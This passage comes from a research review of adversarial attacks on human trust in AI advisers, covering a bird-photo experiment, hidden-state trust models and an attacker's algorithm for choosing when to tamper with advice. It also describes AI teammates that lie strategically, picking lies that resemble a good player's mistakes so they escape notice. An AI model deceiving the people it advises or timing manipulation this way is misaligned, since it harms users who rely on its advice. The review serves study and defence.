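The groups did not differ in switch fraction, which makes the gap in accuracy harder to interpret. In Phase 2, the switch fraction is the share of a participant's first mistakes that she corrected by taking the model's answer. If the attack works by making people dismiss good advice, the groups should differ on this measure too, and perhaps more clearly, as they did in the speed-dating experiment by Lu and Yin. Noise may have hidden a difference, because the measure is unstable: someone who disagreed with the model on only two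 photographs can score only 0, 50 or 100%. But it remains unclear how much of the gap in accuracy came from people rejecting advice and how much from their first answers.

With 225 people, the data are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about 0.03 to about 0.56 standard deviations. If the real gap is 0.29, a repeat of the same size would reach significance only about 58% of the time, and researchers would need roughly 370 people to raise that to 80%. The experiment also had three main outcomes, and none of them meets the p-value threshold of 0.017 set by a strict correction for multiple tests. That correction is probably too harsh here, because the outcomes overlap and earlier research had predicted the direction. The survey between the phases also supports the main result, since people rated the model as less reliable, competent and understandable after attacks on high-confidence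 tasks. The effect is likely to be real, but its size is very uncertain. The attack-planning algorithm in the second half of the paper and the suggestion that defenders put decoys among high-confidence tasks are both based on this one comparison.

The choice of wrong label made no significant difference to trust or reliance. Lu and colleagues suspect that their method picked unsuitable labels, because two birds that the network rates as very different may look alike to a person. A simpler explanation may be that someone who recognizes a sparrow knows that all eight other answers are wrong, so the least likely label may not seem much worse than a random one. A comparison with the most similar bird would have been a stronger test, because people also mix up small brown birds.

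### The missing comparison with no attack

All four groups faced attacks, so the experiment can show that one way of choosing which tasks to attack did more damage than another, but not how much damage either did. The paper describes attacks on high-confidence tasks as causing a larger "decrease" in reliance, but it reports no starting level of reliance.

The published results are consistent with random attacks being nearly harmless or doing serious damage. Suppose, using invented figures, that the reliance fraction was 80% after random attacks and 74% after attacks on high-confidence tasks. If people who had seen no attack would have scored 81%, random attacks do little damage, and almost all the damage from the high-confidence attacks comes from the choice of tasks. If they would have scored 95%, any five errors do serious damage, and choosing the tasks well adds only a little more.

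Lu and Yin's earlier work gives some reason to expect that the full loss is larger than the gap between the groups. In the bird experiment, an attacker who attacked five of the eight high-confidence photographs left the model right on three of them, or 38%, while random attacks left it right on about 69%. Those figures are close to the 40% and 70% agreement of Lu and Yin's two lower versions. A group without attacks would have been near the 100% version, on which people relied most. But this extrapolates from speed dating to birds, and a control group of about 56 more participants would have settled the question.

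Researchers could also measure each person's reliance before the attack begins. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, argues that any study of failing AI advice needs such a baseline. Liu divides each person's performance after the advice fails by their performance before it, so a fall from 90% to 81% gives a score of 0.9. This separates people who were already weak at the task from people whom the bad advice made worse. In data from a trip-planning study, an apparent difference between simpler and more complex conditions shrank substantially once Liu accounted for starting performance.

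Random assignment already gives some protection against that problem in the bird experiment, because the groups should have started out about equal. With a baseline, researchers could also measure the size of the loss, but they would need a control group too, since people's reliance may drift over 26 photographs even without an attack. Liu also warns that people who refuse all advice can look resilient while the advice is bad, and recommends measuring performance with good advice as well, because that is when a trust-lowering attack does harm.

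### From bird photographs to real advisers

Agreement among strangers is an imperfect guide to how sure one person feels. A keen birdwatcher may be certain about a photograph that divides everyone else. People can also agree and be wrong. Jones and colleagues, who asked each student to rate their confidence from 0 to 100%, first tested their questions on 90 undergraduates. Only 19% got one of the two-option questions right, so 81% agreed on the wrong answer. The consensus measure would count that question as a high-confidence task, and an honest adviser would lose trust by answering it correctly.

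Errors of this sort probably made the measured effect in the bird experiment too small, because they put some photographs in the wrong half and so reduced the difference between the groups. An attacker who knew what a particular user felt sure about might be more effective than the experiment suggests.

The participants had a few minutes' training, a small payment and no stake in whether a bird was a gull. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Workers in a hurry may overlook errors that a professional would catch, which would make the attack look weaker than it is. It could also look stronger, because a professional may know the adviser's record over thousands of cases and keep trusting it after five bad ones. She may also hear from colleagues or the vendor that the system is normally reliable, and she can report a strange recommendation to someone who will investigate it.

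The attacks were also frequent. Tampering with five of the 16 photographs cut the model's accuracy from 96% to about two-thirds. Participants who became wary of the model had good reason to, and they had no earlier experience with it to weigh against its mistakes. The experiment doesn't show whether tampering with one answer in a hundred would have any effect, although a patient attacker would presumably want to attack at about that rate.

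The experiment also doesn't show how long the suspicion lasts. Phase 2 came minutes after the attacks, and the published result averages over all ten photographs, so a gap that closed after the fifth would look much like one that persisted. The spacecraft students' trust in their diagnostic aid began to return while it kept giving correct diagnoses. Fan and colleagues found in *When AI Persuades* that people's trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation in front of them and carried over little from one task to the next. Trust declined slowly when people repeatedly caught misleading explanations, and a run of honest ones restored it. That attack was meant to keep people's trust, but if trust usually carries over so little, an attacker who wants people to keep under-relying on the AI might have to keep tampering. The birdwatchers got no feedback, so they could not confirm that the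 model was right again, which put them at a disadvantage in recovering their trust.

### Replications and later experiments

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the bird experiment, either with the same task or with a language model as the adviser. Several later studies are similar to one part of it.

The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues is the closest test of errors on easy tasks, and it does not support the bird result. They recruited enough people to have a better than 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the gap in reliance between the bird groups. Their contrast between easy and hard errors was also sharper, but they found a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Everyone in the diagram experiment saw every failure, so the two results can both be right if easy errors matter because they are easier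 to notice. If that explanation is wrong, the diagram experiment is a reason to doubt the bird result, because it is later and larger.

The nearest evidence on language models comes from the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied. Without feedback, those students kept giving in to an adviser with a bad record. The participants in the bird experiment had no feedback either, but they still seem to have reacted to where the errors occurred. Besides the students' misplaced confidence, one reason for the difference may be that their adviser could argue for its answers, while the bird adviser only gave labels such as "gull". An attacker who wants people to distrust a chatbot might therefore have to overcome its persuasiveness, but no experiment has tested this.

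*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system that attacked people who could see its record. Twenty-five teams of three students each answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI teammate. In each round, the players divided points among the answers according to whom they believed. Everyone then saw the right answer, and the team scored the points it had placed on it. The AI was correct 75% of the time for the first ten rounds. In the remaining 15, it chose when to lie, using a model to predict how the players' trust would change.

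This design has the baseline that the bird experiment lacks, and the players relied less on the AI's answers as the lies accumulated. The decline was clear for one of the two versions of the attacker (p < 0.001) and weak for the other. But the attacker's goal was to lower the team's score while keeping its influence for as long as possible, so losing the players' trust worked against that goal. The game also ended while the attack was still under way, so Musaffar and colleagues could not measure whether the players would have kept rejecting the AI once it became honest. Phase 2 of the bird experiment did measure this.

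They also tested four language models in the players' place. Each model received the record of who had been right in earlier rounds, the team's chat and the available answers, and had to divide the points itself. All four scored significantly worse in the rounds under attack. The models that reason step by step lost the most, partly because they had scored highest before the attacks began. A lying adviser can therefore harm an AI decision-maker as well as a human one. This experiment had no honest final phase either, so it remains unknown whether a language model would keep distrusting the adviser once its advice was good again.

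Other work has examined attack timing without repeating the experiment. Fan and colleagues simulated attackers who strike early, late or at both ends of a series of tasks. The study had no human participants, and its simulated users lose trust after a bad answer because the equations are written that way. Li and Yin (2024), two of the Purdue researchers, turned to the explanations that accompany an adviser's recommendations. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* studies how someone could use a model of human behaviour to tamper with those explanations.

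## Modelling hidden trust and choosing when to attack

In the bird experiment, the attacker tampered with five photographs regardless of how the user reacted. An attacker who can watch the user could save effort by checking her reaction before attacking again. The second half of *Strategic Adversarial Attacks* describes an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much the user trusts the adviser. Before each task, it uses this estimate to calculate whether tampering is worth the effort.

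### Estimating trust from decisions

An attacker can't hand out questionnaires, so must infer trust from the advice a user accepts and rejects. One decision is weak evidence, because a user who rejects the answer "gull" may distrust the adviser or may just recognise the bird as a sparrow. A series of decisions is more informative, provided the attacker has a model of how trust affects a user's decisions.

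Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, built the underlying hidden Markov model for ordinary advice, without an attacker. In this model, a person is always in one of a few trust states, which nobody can observe directly. Each state makes her more or less likely to accept advice. Her next state depends on her present state and current circumstances, but not on her earlier states. The model has three parts, which describe her initial trust, how it changes, and how it affects her decisions.

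Li and colleagues fitted the model to decisions by 245 online workers, who each judged whether 20 people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. An AI adviser gave correct advice on 15 of the 20, and the workers saw the correct answer after each decision. The researchers tried models with two to six trust states and found that three worked best. The fitting did not label the states, so the researchers named them low, medium and high trust after checking how often people in each state accepted advice. The model predicted individual decisions better than several standard machine-learning methods and a model in which people weigh costs against benefits.

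According to the fitted model, errors lowered trust among high-trust people far more when they had followed the wrong recommendation than when they had overruled it. Those who had followed the last recommendation were about 15 percentage points less likely to stay in the high-trust state if they learned it was wrong than if they learned it was right. For those who had overruled it, the difference was less than one point. Overruled errors mattered more to people in the medium-trust state, who were about nine points more likely to drop to low trust if the advice they had overruled was wrong than if it was right.

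The hidden state could be something other than trust, such as boredom. *When To Seek Help* (2024) tested this for a similar model of people supervising an automated system. It compared the model's estimates with people's ratings of their trust in the system on an 11-point scale. The estimated probability of high trust rose with the ratings along an S-shaped curve. This is some reason to call the state trust, although the people in that study faced no attacker.

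### Adding the attacker to the model

Lu and colleagues adapted the model to a user under attack. It has four quantities for each task *t*:

- zₜ is the user's trust state, which is hidden.
- sₜ is 1 if the attacker predicts that she will be confident about the task, and 0 if not.
- aₜ is 1 if the attacker tampers with the task, and 0 if not.
- dₜ is 1 if she accepts the recommendation, and 0 if she rejects it.

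This version is called an input-output hidden Markov model, because sₜ and aₜ go in and dₜ comes out. Two sets of probabilities connect them:

Transition: P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ)

Acceptance: P(dₜ = 1 | zₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one trust state to another when a recommendation appears. The acceptance probabilities give the chance that a user in the new state will take the advice. The user doesn't know that anyone has tampered with the task, but she sees the strange recommendation, so aₜ can affect both sets of probabilities.

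The acceptance probabilities reflect the user's rejection of the tampered answer itself, while the transitions reflect the lasting loss of trust that the attacker wants.

Lu and colleagues removed feedback on the previous decision from the inputs to their attack model, which may weaken the model. When Li and colleagues removed this feedback from either the transitions or the acceptance probabilities in the original version, predictions became significantly worse. Li and colleagues also warned that the model might not work where people get no immediate feedback, and the participants in the bird experiment got none.

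### Fitting the model

Even with only two trust states, the model has 17 unknown numbers: eight transition probabilities, eight acceptance probabilities and the chance that a user starts in high trust. If the attacker knew everyone's trust state on every task, he could find these numbers by counting. If he knew the numbers, he could work out the likely states. He knows neither, so he uses a procedure called expectation-maximisation, which alternates between the two:

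1. Guess all the probabilities.
2. Use the guesses and each person's full record of acceptances and rejections to calculate how likely she was to be in each state on each task.
3. Count again, using these likelihoods as fractions. If someone who accepted a recommendation was in high trust with probability 0.8, she adds 0.8 of an acceptance to the high-trust tally and 0.2 to the low-trust tally.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

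The fit never gets worse from one round to the next, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is not the best one, so analysts usually run it from several starting guesses.

Researchers have fitted such models to very small samples. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used data from 16 people and estimated a 94% chance that a person began with low trust. The paper suggests that this was partly because participants had already seen the robot fail in practice trials. An attacker would have little trust to reduce in such a group.

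### Updating the belief after a decision

Once the model is fitted, the attacker can estimate a new user's trust as she works. He never learns her actual state, so he assigns a probability to each possible state, together called a belief, and revises these probabilities after every decision.

Suppose there are two states, and the attacker believes with probability 0.8 that the user is in high trust. A user in high trust accepts 90% of recommendations and a user in low trust accepts 40%. (These numbers are invented.) She rejects one. A rejection has a probability of 0.1 under high trust and 0.6 under low trust, so by Bayes' rule the new belief in high trust, before any change of state, is

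(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 ÷ 0.20 = 0.4

One rejection has halved the belief. An acceptance would only have raised it from 0.8 to 0.9, because the attacker expected her to accept.

The attacker learns much less from a rejection after tampering with an easy task, since nearly everyone rejects the answer "gull" for a clear picture of a sparrow. If users in high trust accept that answer 20% of the time and users in low trust 10%, a rejection lowers the attacker's belief that the user is in high trust only from 0.8 to 0.78. The acceptance probabilities have to depend on the attack and on the user's confidence, or the attacker would mistake a user's ability to spot an obvious error for distrust.

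Her trust may also change when the next recommendation appears. Suppose the attacker's belief that she trusts the adviser is 0.4, and he tampers with the next task. If this gives a trusting user a 30% chance of falling into low trust and a distrustful one a 5% chance of recovering, his belief falls to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.31. If he leaves the task alone, those chances might be 5% and 15%, and his belief rises to 0.47. He then sees her decision and applies Bayes' rule again.

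### What an attack is worth

Lu and colleagues describe the attacker's goal with a utility function, a formula that scores how well an attack has gone:

U = wₐ · N(accept) + wᵣ · N(reject) − c · N(attack)

The N terms count the user's acceptances, the user's rejections and the attacks. The weights wₐ and wᵣ are the attacker's gains from each acceptance and each rejection, and c is the penalty for each attack, including the risk of exposure. In the simulations, wₐ was 0, wᵣ was 0.5 and c ranged from 0 to 0.3. At the highest penalty, an attack had to cause at least 0.6 extra rejections on average for the attacker to break even.

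The formula gives the same credit for every rejection, including rejections of the tampered answers. An attacker could score well by repeatedly showing people absurd answers that they reject, even if they still accepted all the correct ones. A better measure of a trust-lowering attack would count only rejections of unaltered advice.

### Looking ahead

An attack may be worth making even if it lowers the attacker's reward on the current task. Suppose an attack carries a penalty of 0.3, each rejected recommendation is worth 0.5 to the attacker, and the attack makes the user 50 percentage points more likely to reject the current recommendation. The expected gain on this task is 0.25, which is less than the penalty, so an attacker who considers only this task won't attack. If the attack also makes the user 20 points more likely to reject the next recommendation, it adds another 0.10, for a net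 gain of 0.05 over the two tasks.

The algorithm therefore adds the expected gain from the present task to the expected value of what follows:

EU(b, s, a, l) = ρ(b, s, a) + Σ_d P(d | b, s, a) · V(b′, l − 1)

Here b is the attacker's belief, l is the number of tasks left to consider, and ρ is the expected gain on the present task minus the cost of any attack. The sum covers the user's two possible decisions, d. For each decision, b′ is the belief the attacker would hold afterwards, and V is the value of acting as well as possible from then on. The attacker calculates EU with an attack (a = 1) and without one (a = 0), and picks the option with the higher value.

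Planning ahead is difficult because the number of possible futures grows exponentially. Each further task multiplies it by eight, because the task may be easy or hard for the user, the attacker may or may not tamper with the advice, and the user may accept or reject it. Looking two tasks ahead means comparing 16 branches, and looking 20 ahead would mean comparing about 290 quadrillion. Lu and colleagues stop the search at two tasks, the next one and the one after it.

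This shortcut undercounts damage that is spread over several recommendations. Suppose the attack in the example made each of the next five recommendations four percentage points more likely to be rejected. The attacker would gain 0.10 from them in total, but the algorithm would count only the first of the five, value the attack at 0.27 and decide against it. The published formula for V also picks the later action before the later task is known, although the attacker will see that task before acting. As a result, the formula undervalues waiting for an easy photograph.

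### The simulations

Lu and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated users. They first generated 500 users who each did 20 bird tasks, half of them under attack, and fitted the attacker's model to this data. They then tested each strategy on 50 new simulated users with 20 tasks each, and ran the comparison five times. They compared the algorithm with four simpler strategies: never attacking, attacking each task with a probability of 50%, attacking every task that the confidence predictor rated high-confidence, and attacking every task.

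The cost of an attack was fixed in one version of the test. In the other, it rose by 5% with every attack, so a twentieth attack would cost about two and a half times as much as the first. A rising cost might represent a growing risk of discovery.

The first test simulated users with a hidden Markov model fitted to the 16 Phase 1 decisions of the people in the bird experiment. The algorithm did about as well as attacking every task when the penalty for each attack was low, and about as well as never attacking when it was very high. It beat all four alternatives at moderate penalties, where choosing the right moment matters most, and nearly always earned the most per attack. The pattern was similar when the penalty rose.

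The result at high cost suggests that the attacks were weak. Since the highest cost was 0.3, a typical attack on these users apparently caused at most about 0.6 extra rejections over the two tasks that the algorithm considers, including rejections of the tampered answer.

The second test used equal numbers of two invented types of user. Sceptics rarely accepted advice, while willing users accepted most of it unless it looked obviously wrong.

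| Chance of accepting the advice | Sceptic | Willing user |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence task, no attack | 40% | 90% |
| High-confidence task, attack | 30% | 20% |
| Low-confidence task, no attack | 20% | 80% |
| Low-confidence task, attack | 10% | 60% |

The algorithm again beat the alternatives, and the table shows how this is possible. At 0.5 per rejection, an attack on a sceptic earns only 0.05, while an attack on a willing user earns 0.35 on a high-confidence task and 0.10 on a low-confidence one. If an attack costs 0.2, it is profitable only against a willing user on a high-confidence task. An attacker who tampers with every high-confidence task gains 0.15 each time on willing users and loses 0.15 each time on sceptics, so he breaks even. If half of 20 tasks are high-confidence, an attacker who can tell the two types apart gains about 1.5 per willing user and loses nothing on sceptics.

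But these users have no memory, so attacks can't lower their trust. They are as likely to accept an untouched recommendation after ten attacks as before the first. All the attacker's gains come from users rejecting tampered answers. The second test shows that the algorithm can identify the type of user and choose tasks accordingly, even when its model of people is wrong. It provides no evidence that the algorithm can make people reject good advice.

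The first test does include changes in trust, but it is partly circular. The simulated users came from the same kind of model that the attacker then fitted to them, so the attacker started with the right kind of model and only had to estimate its parameters. Real users may hold grudges, get tired or talk to colleagues, and the model includes none of this. No one has tested the adaptive attack on real people.

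### What the attacker has to know

The algorithm also needs information that a real attacker may not have. He has to see each decision, because otherwise he cannot revise his belief in response to the user. Someone who has broken into the software that displays the advice could probably read the decisions too. Someone who puts tape on road signs could not. (A defender who holds the same records could run the same calculation to notice trust falling.)

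The attacker also has to predict which tasks users feel sure about. Lu and colleagues could train their predictor on the pilot study's answers, but someone attacking a hospital's X-ray software would need radiologists to label the data.

Data on how people behave under attack may be the hardest thing for an attacker to get. The bird experiment supplied 3,600 Phase 1 decisions, 1,125 of them on tampered photographs. The simulated attacker had 10,000 decisions to learn from, half of them on attacked tasks. To collect that much from the real target, an attacker would have to attack it thousands of times before the planned attack began, with a good chance of being discovered. Hiring people to do an imitation of the task would be safer. This is cheap when the task involves bird photographs, since the base pay for all 225 participants came to $270. Hiring specialists would cost much more, and strangers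 doing an imitation task may not react as the real users would.

Similar methods have influenced real people in other settings. Li and Yin used learned models of behaviour to alter an adviser's explanations, which made people's decisions significantly less fair, and most people noticed nothing odd. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a hidden-state model with belief updating and looking ahead to choose which pieces of analysis to show people to help them decide. In an income-prediction task, people shown the chosen analysis made more accurate decisions than people who saw only the AI's recommendation. The model predicted about 74% of decisions on that task, which was evidently enough to be useful. Both studies steered people by changing what they read about a recommendation, but neither tried to wear down trust over a series of tasks, so they make the adaptive attack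 more plausible without testing it.

### A simpler model of trust

An attacker could also use a model with far fewer unknowns. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a running count of successes and failures. Their model uses the Beta distribution, a standard probability distribution for quantities in that range. After nˢ successes and nᶠ failures, trust follows

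t ~ Beta(α₀ + nˢwˢ, β₀ + nᶠwᶠ)

The predicted level of trust is the mean of this distribution, which is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two. The values α₀ and β₀ describe the person's initial attitude, and wˢ and wᶠ are the weights she gives to a success and a failure. Most people gave more weight to a failure.

Suppose α₀ is 8, β₀ is 2, a success adds 2 to α and a failure adds 5 to β (again invented numbers). Trust starts at 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. If the adviser's first answer is wrong, trust falls to 8 ÷ 15, or 0.53, and it takes ten correct answers in a row to bring it back to 0.8. If the error comes after 20 correct answers instead, trust falls only from 0.96 to 0.87.

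Trust after all 21 answers is 0.87 in both cases, because the model counts successes and failures but ignores their order. But the early error leaves the user with less trust during the 20 answers in between, so an attacker who wants as many rejections as possible should attack early. The hidden Markov model has no such rule, because an error does the same damage on the hundredth task as on the second if the user is in the same trust state. A long good record therefore protects the adviser only by making high trust more likely. The bird experiment can't help decide between the models on this point.

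Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones that detected threats imperfectly. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model received the ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth one after that, and its predictions of the rest had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. The error grew to 0.085 when the model received only every 25th rating. An attacker would normally have no ratings and would have to use weights fitted to other people.

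The participants also differed a great deal. Most reacted roughly as the model predicts, but some people's trust swung up and down, and four almost always reported very low trust, so attacks on them would be wasted. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also reports three types of people, along with a model that predicts a person's type from those characteristics, which an attacker could use to choose targets in advance. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, instead used linear equations that switch so that good and bad performance can affect trust differently. They fitted the equations to data from 51 people and judged that parameters for clusters of similar people might be good enough to monitor trust with few questionnaires.

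The Beta model is easier to fit than the hidden Markov model, but it lacks much of what an attacker needs to lower trust. It predicts ratings rather than decisions, so the attacker would have to add a rule for how trust leads to acceptance. It treats all errors alike, so it cannot represent the finding that errors on high-confidence tasks do more damage. It also requires users to learn immediately whether each answer was right, which the birdwatchers never did.

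A version of it has also done poorly against live people. In the trivia game that Musaffar and colleagues ran, one of the two lying advisers planned its lies with an extended Beta model, and the other used a neural network trained on data from players. The Beta model's predictions of how players would divide their points were less accurate than assuming an equal split. The 12 teams that faced the Beta attacker scored lower than before the lies began, but the drop could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The 13 teams that faced the neural network had a statistically significant drop (p < 0.01).

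The Beta attacker did worse in this comparison even though it could plan further ahead. Its model uses only a tally of right and wrong answers, so it could plan the whole remaining game, while the neural-network attacker planned five rounds ahead. An accurate model of the players may therefore matter more than a long plan, although the two attackers also had slightly different goals. The abstract of the paper's 2026 version describes the psychological model more favourably, as not lagging too far behind the neural network at predicting how players rate their teammates.

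## When lost trust helps the attacker and when it hinders

The lying advisers in the trivia game had to limit how often they lied, because they could not influence players who had stopped believing them. An attacker who wants people to ignore good advice does not have this constraint, because losing their trust is the goal.

A tampered answer causes a wrong decision if the user follows it, and it can also change how she uses later answers. How much harm the lost trust does depends mostly on whether she is better or worse at the task than the adviser.

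### A model with a threshold

In *Position*, Fan and colleagues describe a simple model of this trade-off. A user works through *n* tasks and carries a reliance score from one to the next. If the score is at or above a threshold, r̂, she takes the adviser's answer without working out her own. If it is below, she uses her own answer. The score changes after each task in two steps:

rₜ₊₁ = γDₜ + (1 − γ)Iₜ₊₁

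Rₜ₊₁ = αRₜ + (1 − α)rₜ₊₁

- Dₜ is how well the adviser did on task *t*, in the user's judgement.
- Iₜ₊₁ covers everything else that affects her reliance on the next task: her self-confidence, the risk, the complexity and the time pressure.
- γ is the weight she gives to the adviser's performance as against those other factors.
- rₜ₊₁ is the fresh score that results.
- Rₜ₊₁ is the running score, which she compares with the threshold.
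- α is the weight of the past. If α is near 1, her reliance changes slowly. If it is near 0, the latest task decides almost everything.

Suppose only performance matters (γ = 1), the running score is 0.8, the threshold is 0.7 and α is 0.2. The adviser makes a bad mistake, and the user scores it 0.3. The running score falls to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, which is below the threshold, so she does the next task herself.

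The attacker in this model knows all of these numbers. He can corrupt the adviser's answers but not the user's own judgement, and he wants as many wrong final decisions as possible, whoever makes them. Because this goal covers both kinds of damage, the model is useful for comparing them.

### One attack, early or late

Fan and colleagues first consider an attacker who can attack only once. Let eᴬ be the user's average loss on a task when she follows a tampered answer, eᴴ when she relies on her own judgment, and eᴹ when she follows the untampered model. The superscripts are labels, not powers. If a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a correct one a loss of 0, these averages are error rates.

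If he attacks the first task, she follows the bad answer, loses trust and does the remaining n − 1 tasks alone. The average loss is

(eᴬ + (n − 1)eᴴ) ÷ n

If he waits for the last task, she follows the honest model until then, and the average loss is

(eᴬ + (n − 1)eᴹ) ÷ n

The two formulas differ only in eᴴ and eᴹ. Take 20 tasks, a tampered answer that is always wrong, a user who errs 40% of the time and a model that errs 4% of the time, as in the earlier example of lost reliance. The early attack gives (1 + 19 × 0.4) ÷ 20 = 0.43, and the late one gives (1 + 19 × 0.04) ÷ 20 = 0.088. That is 8.6 wrong decisions against fewer than two. Now swap the error rates, so that the user is the expert and the model is the weak one:

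| Share of decisions that are wrong | User errs 40%, model 4% | User errs 4%, model 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Attack on the first task | 0.43 | 0.088 |
| Attack on the last task | 0.088 | 0.43 |

With the weak user, the early attack adds 0.39 to the error rate. Only 0.048 of this comes from the tampered answer itself, and the other 0.342 comes from 19 tasks on which the attacker left the advice unchanged. The early attack helps the expert user, because she had been following a bad adviser and one glaring error made her stop.

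Distrust protects the user on balance whenever (n − 1)(eᴹ − eᴴ) exceeds eᴬ − eᴹ, that is, when the error she avoids by working alone is greater than the extra error from the one bad answer. If many tasks remain, she needs only a small advantage over the model. A trust-lowering attack therefore makes sense only against people who are worse at the task than their adviser.

### Two attacks and the return of trust

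An attacker who can tamper with only two answers has to consider whether the user's trust recovers between attacks. If he attacks the first two tasks, the second attack achieves nothing because the user has already stopped following the adviser. The same happens if he attacks the last two. If he attacks the first and last tasks, she may have started following the adviser again in between, in which case she follows both tampered answers.

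Fan and colleagues simulated attacks over ten tasks, with a model that is right 80% of the time and a person who is right 90% of the time. No real people took part, and the researchers assumed the accuracies, the threshold and the rate at which trust changes. The attacker's best plan used two attacks, one at the beginning and one at the end. With more attacks, the damage levelled off or fell.

With those accuracies, the formulas give an error rate of 0.28 for a single attack on the last task. Attacking the last two tasks lowers it to 0.27, because after the first attack the user does the last task herself, and she is better at it than the model. If she works alone for three tasks after an attack on the first task and then returns to the model, attacking the first and last tasks gives 0.33. If she never returns, attacking only the first task gives 0.19, which is lower than the 0.20 with no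 attack.

The simulation therefore describes an attacker who needs to be trusted, and the advice to space attacks out follows largely from the assumption that people are more accurate than the model. Fan and colleagues call this assumption conservative and say that it doesn't always hold. They also varied both accuracies between 20% and 80%, and found that the damage was greatest when both were low and that the person's accuracy mattered more. This result is hard to interpret because their measure counts every wrong decision, including those that an inaccurate person and an inaccurate model would have made without an attack.

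A bigger problem is that the formula for a single early attack and the plan of attacking first and last make opposite assumptions about how the user's trust returns. The formula holds only if she distrusts the adviser for the rest of the session, even though every later answer is untampered. Fan and colleagues get this lasting distrust by assuming that a user who doesn't trust the adviser always judges its answers to be failures. The plan of attacking first and last works only if she notices that the answers in the middle are good. In the example above, her score had dropped to 0.40. If she then gives one good answer a score of 0.85, her reliance rises back to 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.76, and she is following the adviser again after a single task on her own.

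The simulation also uses an α of 0.8, while the analysis assumes a low α. With α at 0.8, the same bad mistake lowers her trust only from 0.8 to 0.70, which is exactly the threshold, so she keeps following the advice.

Recovery also changes the best strategy for an attacker who wants to lower trust. Suppose the weak user from the 20-task example works alone for four tasks after an attack and then returns to the adviser. A single early attack now gives an error rate of 0.16 instead of 0.43, which removes most of the harm but is still worse for her than the late attack. To restore the harm, the attacker has to attack again each time she returns. Four attacks, on tasks 1, 6, 11 and 16, give an error rate of 0.52. More attacks therefore help this attacker, up to one for each recovery, and he has no reason to leave a long stretch without attacks in the middle.

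Another simulation supports the same conclusion. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) used a computer model of human memory that they had built to match data from real participants. The simulated operator looks for a target in drone images and chooses a helper each time. An automated aid answers at once but is right only 70% of the time, while a human commander is always right but takes five seconds. The operator recalls earlier choices, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones, and picks the helper it expects to be faster.

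The researchers then made the aid fail more often. When they spread the extra failures at random over 143 trials, the operator's use of the commander rose by 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on how much information the screen gave about the aid. When they concentrated about the same number of failures in the first third of the trials, it rose by a further 7 to 9 points. Lebiere and colleagues counted how often the operator turned away from the aid, so by their measure an early, concentrated attack worked better than a scattered one. This is compatible with the findings of Fan and colleagues, because their attacker wants the user to return to the aid.

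By the end of the 143 trials, after a long stretch without extra failures, the operator's estimate of the aid's reliability had recovered to 81–83%, compared with 77–81% without an attack. A questionnaire at that point would have shown nothing wrong, although the operator had used the aid less over the session. The operator was a computer model, and nobody has run the comparison on people.

*When AI Persuades*, Fan and colleagues' study of persuasive false explanations, provides the best human evidence on how trust carries over from one task to the next. On a seven-point scale, people trusted an answer 0.37 points more if its explanation was honest. Whether the previous explanation had been honest made a difference of 0.01 points. Over the whole sequence, in which most explanations were misleading, average trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5.

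This is weaker evidence against the threshold model than it seems. The model requires a poor answer on one task to reduce reliance on the next, but many participants hadn't noticed that the answers were wrong, so they had no reason to lose trust. Trust on the next task was 4.1 after one apparent detection and close to 2.0 after ten in a row. However, the researchers counted an attack as detected when a participant gave it a trust score of 3 or less. Someone who gives ten low scores in a row probably tends to give low scores anyway, so some of the drop reflects who was left in the group rather than people losing trust.

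### A liar that needs to be believed

The trivia game run by Musaffar and colleagues comes closest to a live test of the trade-off. The team scored only the points its players had placed on the right answer, so a lie could lower the score only if they put points on it.

The AI chose its lies with this in mind. When it lied, it gave the same answer as the player with the best record so far, if that player was wrong in that round. The lie then looked like a mistake that a good player could make. To keep the planning manageable, the researchers also had the AI answer correctly whenever all three players were right. This kept it from contradicting them, which would have been the quickest way to lose their trust.

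The version that planned with the Beta trust model was designed to maximise the gap between the score the team would have had without the AI and the score it had with it. Once the players give the AI no points, that gap is zero, so an attacker with this goal gains nothing from being ignored. The version that planned with a neural network was designed to make the team's score as low as possible, and it did more harm (p < 0.05).

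Both versions lost influence over the rounds, the neural-network version more clearly. The players were right to distrust the AI, because it was deliberately misleading them, but their distrust grew too late to save their scores. Distrust also helps people only if they have something better to turn to and know what it is. The players should have given the points they took away from the AI to their best player, but Musaffar and colleagues found only weak trends in how many points the best and worst players' answers received.

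The lies were also hard to spot from outside. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) found in *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* that simple rules of thumb did not easily identify them.

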